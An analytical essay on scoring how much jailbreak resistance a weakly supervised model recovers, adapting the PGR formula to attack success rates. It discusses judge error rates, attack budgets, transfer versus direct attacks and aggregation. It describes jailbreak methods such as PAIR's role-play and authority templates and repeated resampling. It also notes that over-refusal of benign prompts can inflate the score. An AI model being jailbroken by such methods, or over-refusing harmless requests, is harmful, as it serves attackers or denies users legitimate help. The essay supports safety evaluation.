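# Scoring how much attack resistance a weakly supervised model recovers when the ceiling model can itself be broken

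## What the recovered-performance score measures and what it takes for granted

In weak-to-strong generalization, a large model trained on the labels of a smaller, less accurate model often becomes more accurate than the smaller model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied it with the supervision of future systems in mind. Developers steer language models largely by asking people to rate answers and then reinforcing the highly rated ones, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody can do that reliably for a million lines of unfamiliar code. The researchers therefore replaced the human rater with a small model and measured how much of a large model's ability the small model's flawed labels could bring out.

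The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It is 0 when the large model does no better than the small one, and 1 when it does as well as it would have with correct labels throughout. The usual input is accuracy, but an evaluator may want the same score for how well a weakly supervised model resists attempts to extract harmful answers. The formula is easy to adapt, but the top of the scale is a problem because attackers can often break the model trained on correct labels too, sometimes more easily than they break the small one.

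### The three-model experiment

The experiment needs a task with known answers, a small pretrained model and a large one. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues first split the data in half. They train the small model on one half with the correct labels to make the *weak supervisor*. Its accuracy on separate test data is the zero of the scale. They run the weak supervisor on the other half and keep its predictions as labels, including the errors. The labels are probabilities, so an example can be labeled 0.8 for "yes" instead of just "yes".

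Next they train the large model on those labels, which makes it the *strong student*. Finally they train another copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the *strong ceiling*, which marks 1 on the scale. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure with student and ceiling trained on the same data, so that only the labels differ. Because the two models also share their size and pretraining, any difference between them after training comes from the labels or from chance.

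It isn't obvious that the student should beat its supervisor, because it is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels. With unlimited data it should reproduce them perfectly, including the mistakes, for a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues hope that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so that the labels only have to bring out an existing ability. On this view the ceiling has a fairly clear meaning, which they describe as "everything the strong model knows".

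The score divides the student's improvement over the weak supervisor by the ceiling's improvement over the weak supervisor:

PGR = (accuracy student − accuracy weak) / (accuracy ceiling − accuracy weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6.

In 2023 the OpenAI researchers ran this on base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap after plain fine-tuning on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss, which reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak label, raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.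 On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from close to zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% where supervisor and student were close in size.

Results were worst for reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several answers a person would prefer. Naive training recovered roughly 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to how developers train models to behave safely, so if any of the 2023 figures should guide expectations for safety work, it is probably the 10%.

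The score is still used, although the models are old by now. In 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used it as the success measure for its AI research agents.

### The same formula for attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt built to get a harmful answer out of a model that would refuse the plain request. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. Lower is safer. Since ASR is a failure rate, 1 − ASR can stand in for accuracy, and when one substitutes it into the formula the ones cancel:

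PGR = (ASR weak − ASR student) / (ASR weak − ASR ceiling)

The denominator is the *ceiling gap*, which is how much a model trained on correct labels improves on the weak supervisor. In an ordinary case, again with invented figures, an evaluator sends the same 200 harmful requests, under the same attack, to all three models. The attack succeeds 80 times (40%) against the weak supervisor, 50 times (25%) against the student and 20 times (10%) against the ceiling. The ceiling gap is 30 points and the student has covered 15 of them, so the PGR is 0.5.

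An ASR depends on the attacker and the judge, whereas accuracy is scored against an answer key. The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Most evaluators use a model. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), for instance, a GPT-4o classifier decides whether a model has declined a harmful request, and GPT-4o-mini grades harmfulness from 0 to 1 on a separate benchmark. Such judges make errors, and careful researchers check them by hand. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two of the researchers independently labelled 1,200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. On those responses, the difference they were studying was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by the judge's. The interval around the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the check supports the direction of the effect much better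 than its size.

The attacker matters at least as much. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker adjusts to the particular model or defence under test. In PAIR, for example, an attacking language model sends a prompt, reads the target's reply, rewrites the prompt and tries again. The *attack budget* is the number of attempts it may make on each request. The wording of the attacker's instructions also affects the success rate, even when the method and budget are fixed. PAIR was released with three templates for these instructions, based on role-play, logical appeal and the endorsement of an authority. The case study in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that each template succeeded on requests where others failed. The paper recommends reporting the rate for every variant, along with the best and the mean. A PGR is calculated from three attack success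 rates, so it depends on these attacker choices too.

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so evaluators also measure the *over-refusal rate*, the share of *benign look-alike prompts* that the model refuses. Look-alike prompts are harmless requests whose wording resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. *Spectral Unforgetting* measures over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, a public test set made for this purpose. The ASR form of PGR does not account for over-refusal.

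### What accuracy tasks supply for free

The score assumes that the ceiling model clearly outperforms the weak supervisor, since otherwise there is no gap to recover. It also assumes that the ceiling model's performance is close to what one wants, so that a PGR near 1 is a good result.

Accuracy tasks usually satisfy both assumptions. Given correct labels, a large model should outscore a small one on the same kind of question, and experimenters can choose their models to make sure it does. Wen and colleagues picked their pair partly because the performance gap was substantial. Burns and colleagues mention datasets on which larger models do worse even with correct labels, but an experimenter notices these quickly and can drop them. The ceiling is also usually what one wants, because a model that answers nearly all the questions correctly is a good model for that task.

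The ceiling, scored as 1, is the performance of a model trained on correct labels with one particular recipe, and other models can exceed it. *Trust Functions* (2026) filtered the weak labels down to a trustworthy subset before training the student. On world knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, its students matched and sometimes exceeded the results of training on correct labels. The ceiling also changes with the recipe. When Burns and colleagues gave their reward-modelling students an extra round of training on unlabelled text, they gave the ceiling model the same round because it improved that model too.

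This works for accuracy tasks when the training and test data come from the same distribution, a condition that is easy to overlook. Jeon and colleagues define PGR using three pools of data: the source data that train the weak supervisor, the fine-tuning data that train the student and the ceiling, and the target data on which all three models are tested. They point out that all three pools shared a distribution in the original experiment. When they drew the source data from a different distribution than the other two, the student fell below its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. An attack changes the target data instead. The student and the ceiling train on ordinary prompts, but are tested on prompts designed to be unlike anything a safety trainer wrote.

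### Correct labels are not attack training

The ground truth for a chess puzzle is its best move, but for refusal behaviour it means declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which researchers approximate in different ways. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a harmlessness dataset in which each example pairs a completion that people preferred with one that they rejected, and the model has to pick the preferred one. Ground truth is then a record of human preference, and safety becomes a two-way classification task scored by ordinary accuracy, without any attacks on the model.

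Safety trainers who need full responses as labels often have another model write them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to explain how and why each harmful request was harmful. The researchers removed empty and malformed outputs, audited representative samples from each category of harm, and trained on the rest. They state explicitly that they do not assume model-written responses are safe. This is a reasonable way to make training data, but if an evaluator used such labels for a strong ceiling, "correct" would mean "written by a model and spot-checked".

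Better labels would not solve the main problem, though, because each label only specifies what the model should do with one training prompt. If the harmful prompts in the training set are all plain requests, the model can fit every label by learning to recognise plain harmful requests. A jailbreak keeps the harmful aim but wraps the request in a story, a cipher or a claim of authority, and labels on plain requests don't cover that case even when they are all correct.

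Some evidence from inside models supports this picture. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) examines how safety training changes a model's weights and how that change acts on different prompts. The safety effect did not carry over to jailbreak prompts, which behaved like safe prompts under the change, and more so as the attacks grew stronger. The pattern appeared with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and unlearning (training a model away from harmful responses). Newer training recipes may behave differently.

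Recent measurements on finished products are more mixed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports an unsafe response rate across its tested systems of 11.08% for baseline prompts and 18.65% under attack. But three of the systems (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than at baseline, so jailbreaks don't always beat safety training. However, the developers of such products may well have trained them on known attacks, while a strong ceiling model gets no such training unless the experimenter includes attacks in its data.

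*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that models given the same training fail on different attacks. To check whether this depended on one safety dataset, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning of three one-billion-parameter base models, replacing the safety data with rows from five other public sources. The gap they attribute to a model's ancestry was 0.178, compared with 0.175 with the original data. For PGR, this suggests that two ceiling models trained on exactly the same correct labels can fail on different requests, for reasons that have little to do with the labels.

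### How each assumption fails under attack

The first assumption is that the ceiling model outperforms the weak supervisor. The larger model's extra ability helps it on a quiz but can hurt it under attack. A small model may fail to decode a request in cipher, lose track of an elaborate role-play, or comply with an answer so garbled that the judge does not count it as harmful. The large model understands the request and can give a coherent harmful answer. Correct labels on ordinary prompts lower the large model's ASR, but its greater ability may raise it, and nothing in the formula determines which effect is larger.

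The clearest published case concerns privacy. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used the three-model design to test whether fairness, robustness and privacy pass from a weak model to a strong one, with Pythia models of 14 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers measured privacy with an attack that feeds a model the start of a text from its training data and checks whether the model completes it. When only the weak supervisor was trained with privacy protection, the attack extracted 14% of the completions from the supervisor and 44% from the student. Training the student with protection as well lowered its rate to 26%. The strong ceiling was no more private than the weak supervisor, which the researchers attribute to larger models memorising more of their training data. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is therefore zero or has the wrong sign, so the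 share of it that the student recovers is not a meaningful score.

Memorised text is not a jailbreak, so this example does not prove that jailbreak scales fail in the same way. The robustness results from Pawelczyk and colleagues partly offset it. They tested the models on AdvGLUE++, a set of classification tasks with inputs that an adversary has slightly altered. Without any special training, the ceiling model was the most robust, followed by the student and then the supervisor, as expected. But when they trained only the weak supervisor against altered inputs, its accuracy on them rose from 71% to 78% and the student no longer surpassed it. Training both models that way restored the student's lead, except when the weak supervisor had only 70 million parameters.

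The assumption that the ceiling is close to what one wants can fail even when the gap is wide. In another invented example, the attack succeeds against the weak supervisor on 90% of requests, against the student on 80% and against the ceiling on 70%. The PGR is (90 − 80) / (90 − 70) = 0.5, the same as in the first example, but the student now withstands only one attack in five instead of three in four. Even a student with a perfect score of 1 would fail on 70% of requests.

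PGR still seems a good score for comparing two sets of labels, though it wasn't designed as a safety rating. If correct labels leave a model open to 70% of attacks, the fault lies with the training method, and a student with a PGR of 0.5 has still recovered half of what correct labels can give. But on accuracy tasks, readers have got used to treating performance near the ceiling as nearly good enough, and nothing supports that assumption under attack. Burns and colleagues listed a related question as open work, namely how well models with a high PGR hold up under optimization pressure, for example when reinforcement learning optimizes against a weakly supervised reward model. An adaptive attacker applies similar pressure by searching for inputs on which the model fails.

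Human-supervised data are also not necessarily the best training available against attacks. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares two ways of making models of one to two billion parameters safe. One trains them on PKU-RLHF, a fixed dataset with human supervision, and the other, Self-MOA, runs automated attacks against the model being trained and learns from the results. Models trained with Self-MOA were 17.1% safer on attack datasets. The paper uses "weak supervision" to mean automated supervision, not labels from a smaller model, so this is not a PGR experiment. Still, if an evaluator had used the human-supervised model as the ceiling, the Self-MOA model would have scored well above it, probably because Self-MOA trained on attacks and the fixed dataset did not adapt to the model.

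### No published score on jailbreak success rates

A search of arXiv preprints found no study that computes PGR directly on jailbreak success rates. Pawelczyk and colleagues have the closest design, but they report accuracy on altered inputs rather than PGR, and their attacks are meant to cause wrong classifications and leaked text, not harmful answers. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, have the closest data. They credit PGR to the 2023 experiment and train weak-to-strong pairs on two safety-related preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They count how often the strong model's errors are confident on examples where the weak model was unsure, which is a useful warning sign but involves no attacker. A laboratory may well have an unpublished evaluation, but for now an evaluator who computes the score on attack success rates has no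 published value to compare it with.

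## Measuring the three attack success rates on equal terms

A PGR is calculated from differences between attack success rates (ASRs), so the three rates have to be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a measured ASR as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attacker succeeds on a certain kind of harmful request. They conclude that a comparison is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and the measured rates estimate those probabilities accurately (*measurement validity*).

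Their analogy is a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Both figures may be accurate, and more patients would make them more precise, but the comparison still wouldn't show which drug is better.

To define the probability that an attack success rate estimates, an evaluator has to specify the success criterion, the population of harmful requests, the attacker's access and resources, and the rule for combining several attempts into one verdict per request. PGR requires all four to be the same for the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling.

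### Same requests, same settings, same counting rule

Published comparisons sometimes count successes differently for each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack's score drew on 392 sampled responses per request, so it was in effect the share of requests on which the attack succeeded at least once in 392 tries. The older attack got one response per request. An attack with a 1% chance of succeeding on a request each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so comparing the two scores reveals little about which attack is better.

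An evaluator computing PGR could easily repeat this mistake by taking the weak supervisor's ASR from an earlier run with a different number of retries. Giving the attacker extra attempts against the ceiling model because it rarely breaks would have the same effect.

The three models should also be sampled at the same temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 chat models 49 times per request under 49 settings. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests broken at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. If the three models run at different default temperatures, part of the gap between them may come from the defaults. The system prompt and maximum response length should match for the same reason.

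The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" requests included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that only one in ten requests in the set's political activities category would clearly break the relevant usage policy if answered.

Harmless requests in the test set do not change PGR as long as all three models answer them. Suppose that 40 of the 200 requests are harmless, and that the invented rates from the first example (40% for the weak supervisor, 25% for the student and 10% for the ceiling) apply to the other 160. If every model answers the 40 harmless requests, the measured rates become 52%, 40% and 28%. The gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling shrinks from 30 points to 24, but PGR is still 0.5. If the student is overcautious and refuses half of the harmless requests, its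 measured rate drops to 30% and PGR rises to 0.92, even though it resists attacks no better than before. Someone should therefore check the requests for harmless ones before anyone runs an attack.

A comparison of the three models can be invalid even if the same procedure is used on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that leaks into one system's training data. In a weak-to-strong experiment, test requests could leak into the pool of prompts used to train the student and the ceiling. Those two models would then have been trained on test requests that were absent from the weak supervisor's training data.

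The three attack success rates don't strictly need to be measured with an identical procedure. Measuring toxic speech in English and French, for example, requires a common definition but different test material. Similarly, an adaptive attacker will send different prompts to the three models even when following the same rules against each.

### Which model the attack was built on

In a *direct attack*, the attacker develops its prompts against the model under test. In a *transfer attack*, it develops them against another model and reuses them. Reusing the same prompts on all three models takes less work but isn't necessarily fairer. The model they were developed against will usually look worse than the others, because the attacker searched for its weaknesses.

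Suppose direct attacks succeed against the weak supervisor, student and ceiling at the usual rates of 40%, 25% and 10%, for a PGR of 0.5. If the evaluator instead builds the attack on the weak supervisor alone and reuses it on the other two, the weak supervisor still breaks on 40% of requests, but the student might break on only 15% and the ceiling on 8%. The PGR rises to 25/32, or 0.78. If the evaluator builds the attack on the student, the rates might be 28%, 25% and 8%, and the PGR falls to 3/20, or 0.15. An attack built on the ceiling lowers the weak supervisor's rate but not the ceiling's, which narrows the gap between them and could make it negative. These figures are invented, and real transfer losses may be smaller, but the direction of each bias follows from the design.

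Attacking each model directly, with the same attacker, search procedure and budget, seems the best default. Each success rate then estimates the probability that an attacker with these resources succeeds when targeting that model. But attack developers tend to tune their methods on particular models, and a method tuned on large chat models may work poorly against a small supervisor for reasons unrelated to safety.

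A more elaborate design builds one attack on each of the three models and runs all three attacks on every model. This probably treats the models unequally, because the student and the ceiling start from the same pretrained model. An attack built on one is likely to carry over to the other, so each of them faces nearly two direct attacks, while the weak supervisor faces one. If an evaluator has to rely on transfer, it is better to build the attack on a fourth model unrelated to the other three, and to say that the result covers only attackers who cannot search against the target.

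### What counts as a success

A small model may comply with an attack but produce garbled output. The success criterion determines whether that counts as a successful attack, so the choice of criterion moves the zero point of the scale.

Automated judges differ on what counts as a successful attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on the same human-labelled responses. One, JailbreakRadar, can count an indirect or incomplete answer if it is relevant and makes some progress towards the request. Another, StrongReject, first checks for a refusal and then rates how convincing and specific the answer is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of such judges, instructed its human labellers to look at intent and compliance, so code that would never run could still count as harmful.

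In the running example, suppose the weak supervisor complied with 80 of 200 requests but only 50 of its answers were useful to an attacker. Counting only useful answers lowers its attack success rate from 40% to 25%. The large models write better, so the student's rate falls only from 25% to 23%, and the ceiling's from 10% to 9%. The PGR is (40 − 25) / (40 − 10), or 0.5, if we count compliance, but (25 − 23) / (25 − 9), or about 0.13, if we count useful answers.

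Both criteria are defensible. Usefulness is closer to what matters for real harm, but compliance seems the better choice for PGR, because the labels teach a model when to refuse, and under a usefulness criterion the weak supervisor looks more resistant to attack simply because it writes badly. An evaluator who cares about harm can report the usefulness-based rates separately.

The choice of judge can change even the sign of the gap between two models' attack success rates. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how many of 159 harmful requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts. With one attack and one judge, 97.55% succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B and 92.62% against GPT-4.1-mini, so GPT-4.1-mini looked about five points safer. With a second judge, the rates were 87.99% and 88.59%, so Llama looked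 marginally safer. A PGR that divided by that gap would also have changed sign. The evaluator must therefore use one judge and one written criterion for all three models, and should choose both before seeing any rates.

### Judge errors that cancel and judge errors that don't

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of truly successful attacks that the judge flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. If the true ASR is a, then Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

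measured ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

which one can rearrange as

measured ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a

This is a straight line in a. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on all three models, the constant FPR drops out whenever one measured rate is subtracted from another, and every difference shrinks by the same factor:

measured PGR = [(TPR − FPR) × (a weak − a student)] / [(TPR − FPR) × (a weak − a ceiling)]

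The factor cancels, so the PGR is unchanged. This is an advantage over raw attack success rates, which a bad judge distorts even when its errors are uniform.

A poor judge makes the PGR much less certain because it shrinks the gap between the rates without shrinking the noise. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25. The true rates of 40%, 25% and 10% then become measured rates of 45%, 37.5% and 30%. The PGR is still 0.5, but the ceiling gap falls from 30 points to 15. With 200 requests, the standard error of the ceiling's rate also grows from 2.1 points to 3.2.

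The judge's errors no longer cancel when its error rates differ between models. In this experiment, they are most likely to differ on the weak supervisor, because it is a different size from the other two models and writes poorer text. The table starts from the same true rates and uses a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.06 on the student and the ceiling. All figures are illustrative.

| Judge's errors on the weak supervisor | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
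|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors on any model | 40.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 |
| Same as on the other two | 39.6% | 27.0% | 14.4% | 0.50 |
| More false alarms (FPR 0.20) | 48.0% | 27.0% | 14.4% | 0.63 |
| More misses (TPR 0.70) | 31.6% | 27.0% | 14.4% | 0.27 |

Judging errors on the weak supervisor's outputs can change the student's measured recovery even when the student's own measured attack success rate stays the same. If the judge mistakes the supervisor's garbled refusals for compliance, the supervisor looks less safe than it is, which inflates the student's recovery. If the judge overlooks harmful content in the supervisor's clumsy prose, the supervisor looks safer than it is, and half of the student's recovery disappears.

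A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still produce a misleading comparison of their ASRs. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that each have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The researchers also cite a practical case in which two judges often misread one model's particular way of declining but rarely made that mistake with other models.

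Studies disagree about how large such errors are in practice. In the comparison by Mu, the best judge agreed with the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of responses in the two test sets, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The HarmBench test suite's classifier agreed on 88.3% of the first set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports far worse results from 6,642 human labels. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every pairing of model and attack, the same HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Averaged over judges and attacks, smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to assess.

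Part of the disagreement arises because the audit's labellers saw only responses that a first judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of Mu's two sets also excludes refusals and the better judges still did well on it. Mu's sets are small and English-only, and each comes from researchers who had also proposed one of the judges under test. Neither paper establishes a judge's error rates on the outputs of a new weak supervisor, so the evaluator has to measure them by having people label a sample.

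The useful check that takes the least work is to have people read every response the judge flagged. In the false-alarm row of the table, the judge would flag about 96 of the weak supervisor's 200 responses, 54 of the student's and 29 of the ceiling's, or roughly 180 in all. Human readers would confirm 72, 45 and 18 of them. The confirmed counts give a PGR of (72 − 45) / (72 − 18) = 0.5, which is correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes the same correction by multiplying a measured ASR by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This correction removes false alarms completely, even when their rate differs between models.

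It does nothing about misses, because nobody reads the unflagged responses. The confirmed counts give the right PGR only if the judge's TPR is the same on all three models. To test that, people also have to label a random sample of unflagged responses from each model, and the weak supervisor's deserve the most attention. With both error rates estimated for a model, the evaluator can solve the straight-line equation for its true rate:

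a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the false-alarm row, this gives the correct value for the weak supervisor, (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.40. The interval on the final score should include the uncertainty in the estimated error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model, which few jailbreak studies do.

### How the attack budget moves the score

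Real attackers can retry, so the ASR depends on N, the number of attempts allowed per request. Suppose the probability p that a single attempt succeeds is 0.30 against the weak supervisor, 0.15 against the student and 0.10 against the ceiling. Assume also that p is the same for every request and that attempts are independent. A model then resists all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, so its ASR is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows how the score changes with N in this invented example. Its last column uses a logarithmic version of PGR, explained below.

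| Attempts per request | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR on log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 55.6% | 41.0% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 99.99% | 98.3% | 92.8% | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.5% | 0.06 | 0.77 |

Every row uses the same models and the same attack, but an evaluator could get a flattering score by stopping at one attempt or a damning score by continuing to 50. The ceiling gap widens from 20 points to 42, then shrinks to half a point as all three rates approach 100%.

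The PGR falls because attacks soon succeed against the weak supervisor on every request. The score is then roughly the student's share of unbroken requests divided by the ceiling's, which is (0.85/0.90)^N here, so each further attempt multiplies it by about 0.94. The student withstands a single attempt nearly as well as the ceiling does, but after 50 attempts the score is only about 0.06.

Taking the logarithm of the surviving share undoes the repetition. Since log(1 − p)^N equals N × log(1 − p), the budget becomes a common factor:

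PGR on log scale = [log(1 − ASR student) − log(1 − ASR weak)] / [log(1 − ASR ceiling) − log(1 − ASR weak)]

N appears in every term and cancels, leaving (log 0.85 − log 0.70) / (log 0.90 − log 0.70), or 0.77, at every budget. This differs slightly from the one-attempt PGR of 0.75 because the logarithm stretches the scale a little.

Even when its assumptions hold, the logarithmic score can't be computed if any of the three models has no unbroken requests left, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. After 50 attempts on each of 200 requests, the expected number of unbroken requests is about one for the ceiling, 0.06 for the student and practically zero for the weak supervisor. The evaluator therefore has to use few enough attempts that all three models still have some unbroken requests.

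A deeper problem is the assumption that every request is equally easy to break, when some harmful requests succeed almost every time and others almost never. After many attempts the easy requests have already succeeded, so the share that has not depends on how many requests almost never succeed, and the average chance per attempt no longer determines it.

Feng and colleagues model this by letting the success chance vary from request to request according to a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. They prove that for large N the surviving share is approximately a constant times N^(−α), so it falls as a power of the budget, much more slowly than the exponential decline in the table. α describes the shape of the distribution near 0, where attacks rarely succeed, and a low α means that many requests are nearly immune.

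On the logarithmic scale, each model's term is now a constant minus α × log N. The constants differ between models, so log N doesn't cancel at ordinary budgets. As N grows, the score approaches (α weak − α student) / (α weak − α ceiling), a ratio that reflects the hard requests and may be only weakly related to the one-attempt rates.

The size of the drift depends on whether the three models differ in how much their chance of being broken varies across requests. In one example, the average chances stay at 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, but each model's chances follow a Beta distribution across requests, with α equal to those averages and β equal to 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90. The logarithmic score then barely changes, from 0.77 at one attempt to 0.76 at 50, and the ordinary PGR stays much higher than in the table, at 0.70 for ten attempts and 0.66 for 50. In a second example, the weak supervisor and the student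 have chances of 0.30 and 0.15 on every request, while the ceiling is immune on half of them and has a chance of 0.20 on the rest, so its average is still 0.10. The logarithmic score then falls from 0.77 at one attempt to 0.65 at ten and 0.57 at 50, and the ordinary PGR at 50 is practically zero.

That zero is correct, because against an attacker with 50 attempts, the ceiling protects half of the requests and the student protects none. The ordinary PGR at a stated budget measures how much of the gap the student recovers against an attacker with that budget. The logarithmic score is better used to check how much of the change with budget comes only from repeated attempts. It seems sensible to fix one main budget in advance, based on how many attempts an attacker in deployment could make, and to report the ordinary PGR at several smaller budgets alongside it.

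Large budgets are expensive to test, and Feng and colleagues offer a way to extrapolate. They fit α to the results of a small budget n and then scale up the surviving share:

ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 80% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted ASR at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.3, or about 90%. Across the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge tested, predicting the ASR at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts gave an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 points when each request's observed success share was treated as its true chance of success. The smaller error is minor against a ceiling gap of 30 points. But most of the measured rates at 1,000 attempts were above 90%, and if all three models are that close to 100%, the gap may be no larger than the error.

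Judge errors also no longer cancel when an attack gets repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, then a model that never gives a harmful answer still appears broken on about 40% of requests after 50 attempts. The measured at-least-once rate is no longer a straight-line function of the true one, so PGR changes even when the judge is equally bad on all three models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack that relied on heavy resampling and had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for precision. They advise collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

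### Average success and broken at least once

An evaluator who makes many attempts per request can report the mean ASR, which is the share of all attempts that succeed, or the at-least-once rate, which is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for the same runs, and the two can differ widely.

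One of their tests used human-written attack prompts to make 339 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. The target was Qwen3-8B, both as released and after each of two kinds of additional safety training. Against the released model, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and every request had at least one success. After the first kind of training, the mean ASR was 1.4%, but 90.6% of requests still had at least one success. After the second, the figures were 0.7% and 61.6%. The two trained models look very safe and nearly equal by mean ASR, but the second resisted every attempt on about four times as many requests as the first.

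A PGR could vary widely with the choice of attack success rate, as these results illustrate, although they don't come from a weak-to-strong experiment. If the released model is set at 0 and the second trained model at 1, the first trained model, in the student's place, scores (31.5 − 1.4) / (31.5 − 0.7), or 0.98, on mean ASR and (100 − 90.6) / (100 − 61.6), or 0.24, on the at-least-once rate. The logarithmic version is undefined because the released model has no surviving requests.

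The same figures show that requests differ in difficulty. If every request had a 0.7% chance of breaking on each of 339 independent attempts, about 91% of them would have broken at least once. Only 61.6% did, so the successes were concentrated on some of the requests.

Mean ASR is useful for PGR because it doesn't saturate as the budget grows, uniform judge errors still cancel, and it is less noisy, since it uses every attempt. But it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who needs only one harmful answer. A mean of 1.4% poorly describes a model that breaks at least once on nine requests out of ten. Both the mean and at-least-once versions of PGR belong in the results, with the at-least-once version as the headline if the claim is about a persistent attacker.

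Running plain requests, without any attack, at the full budget on the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling shows how much of each model's ASR comes from the attack and how much from asking many times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature, and got at least one answer judged successful on 83% of the requests. The best attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

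### Combining several attacks into one score

Most evaluations use more than one attack, and how they combine the results can matter more than any single result. Here are invented rates for three attacks.

| | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Ceiling gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 30% | 15% | 45 points | 0.67 |
| Attack B | 40% | 38% | 35% | 5 points | 0.40 |
| Attack C | 12% | 13% | 10% | 2 points | −0.50 |
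| Average of the three PGRs | | | | | 0.19 |
| Average the rates, then divide | 37.3% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 17.3 points | 0.60 |
| Each model's worst attack | 60% | 38% | 35% | 25 points | 0.88 |

Averaging the PGRs is the most obvious method but also the worst, because it gives attack C as much weight as attack A even though attack C hardly distinguishes the models. Out of 200 requests, the ceiling model resists four more than the weak supervisor, and the student resists two fewer. These small differences produce a PGR of −0.5, which lowers the average to 0.19. If the student had resisted two more requests, attack C would have scored 0 and the average would have been 0.36.

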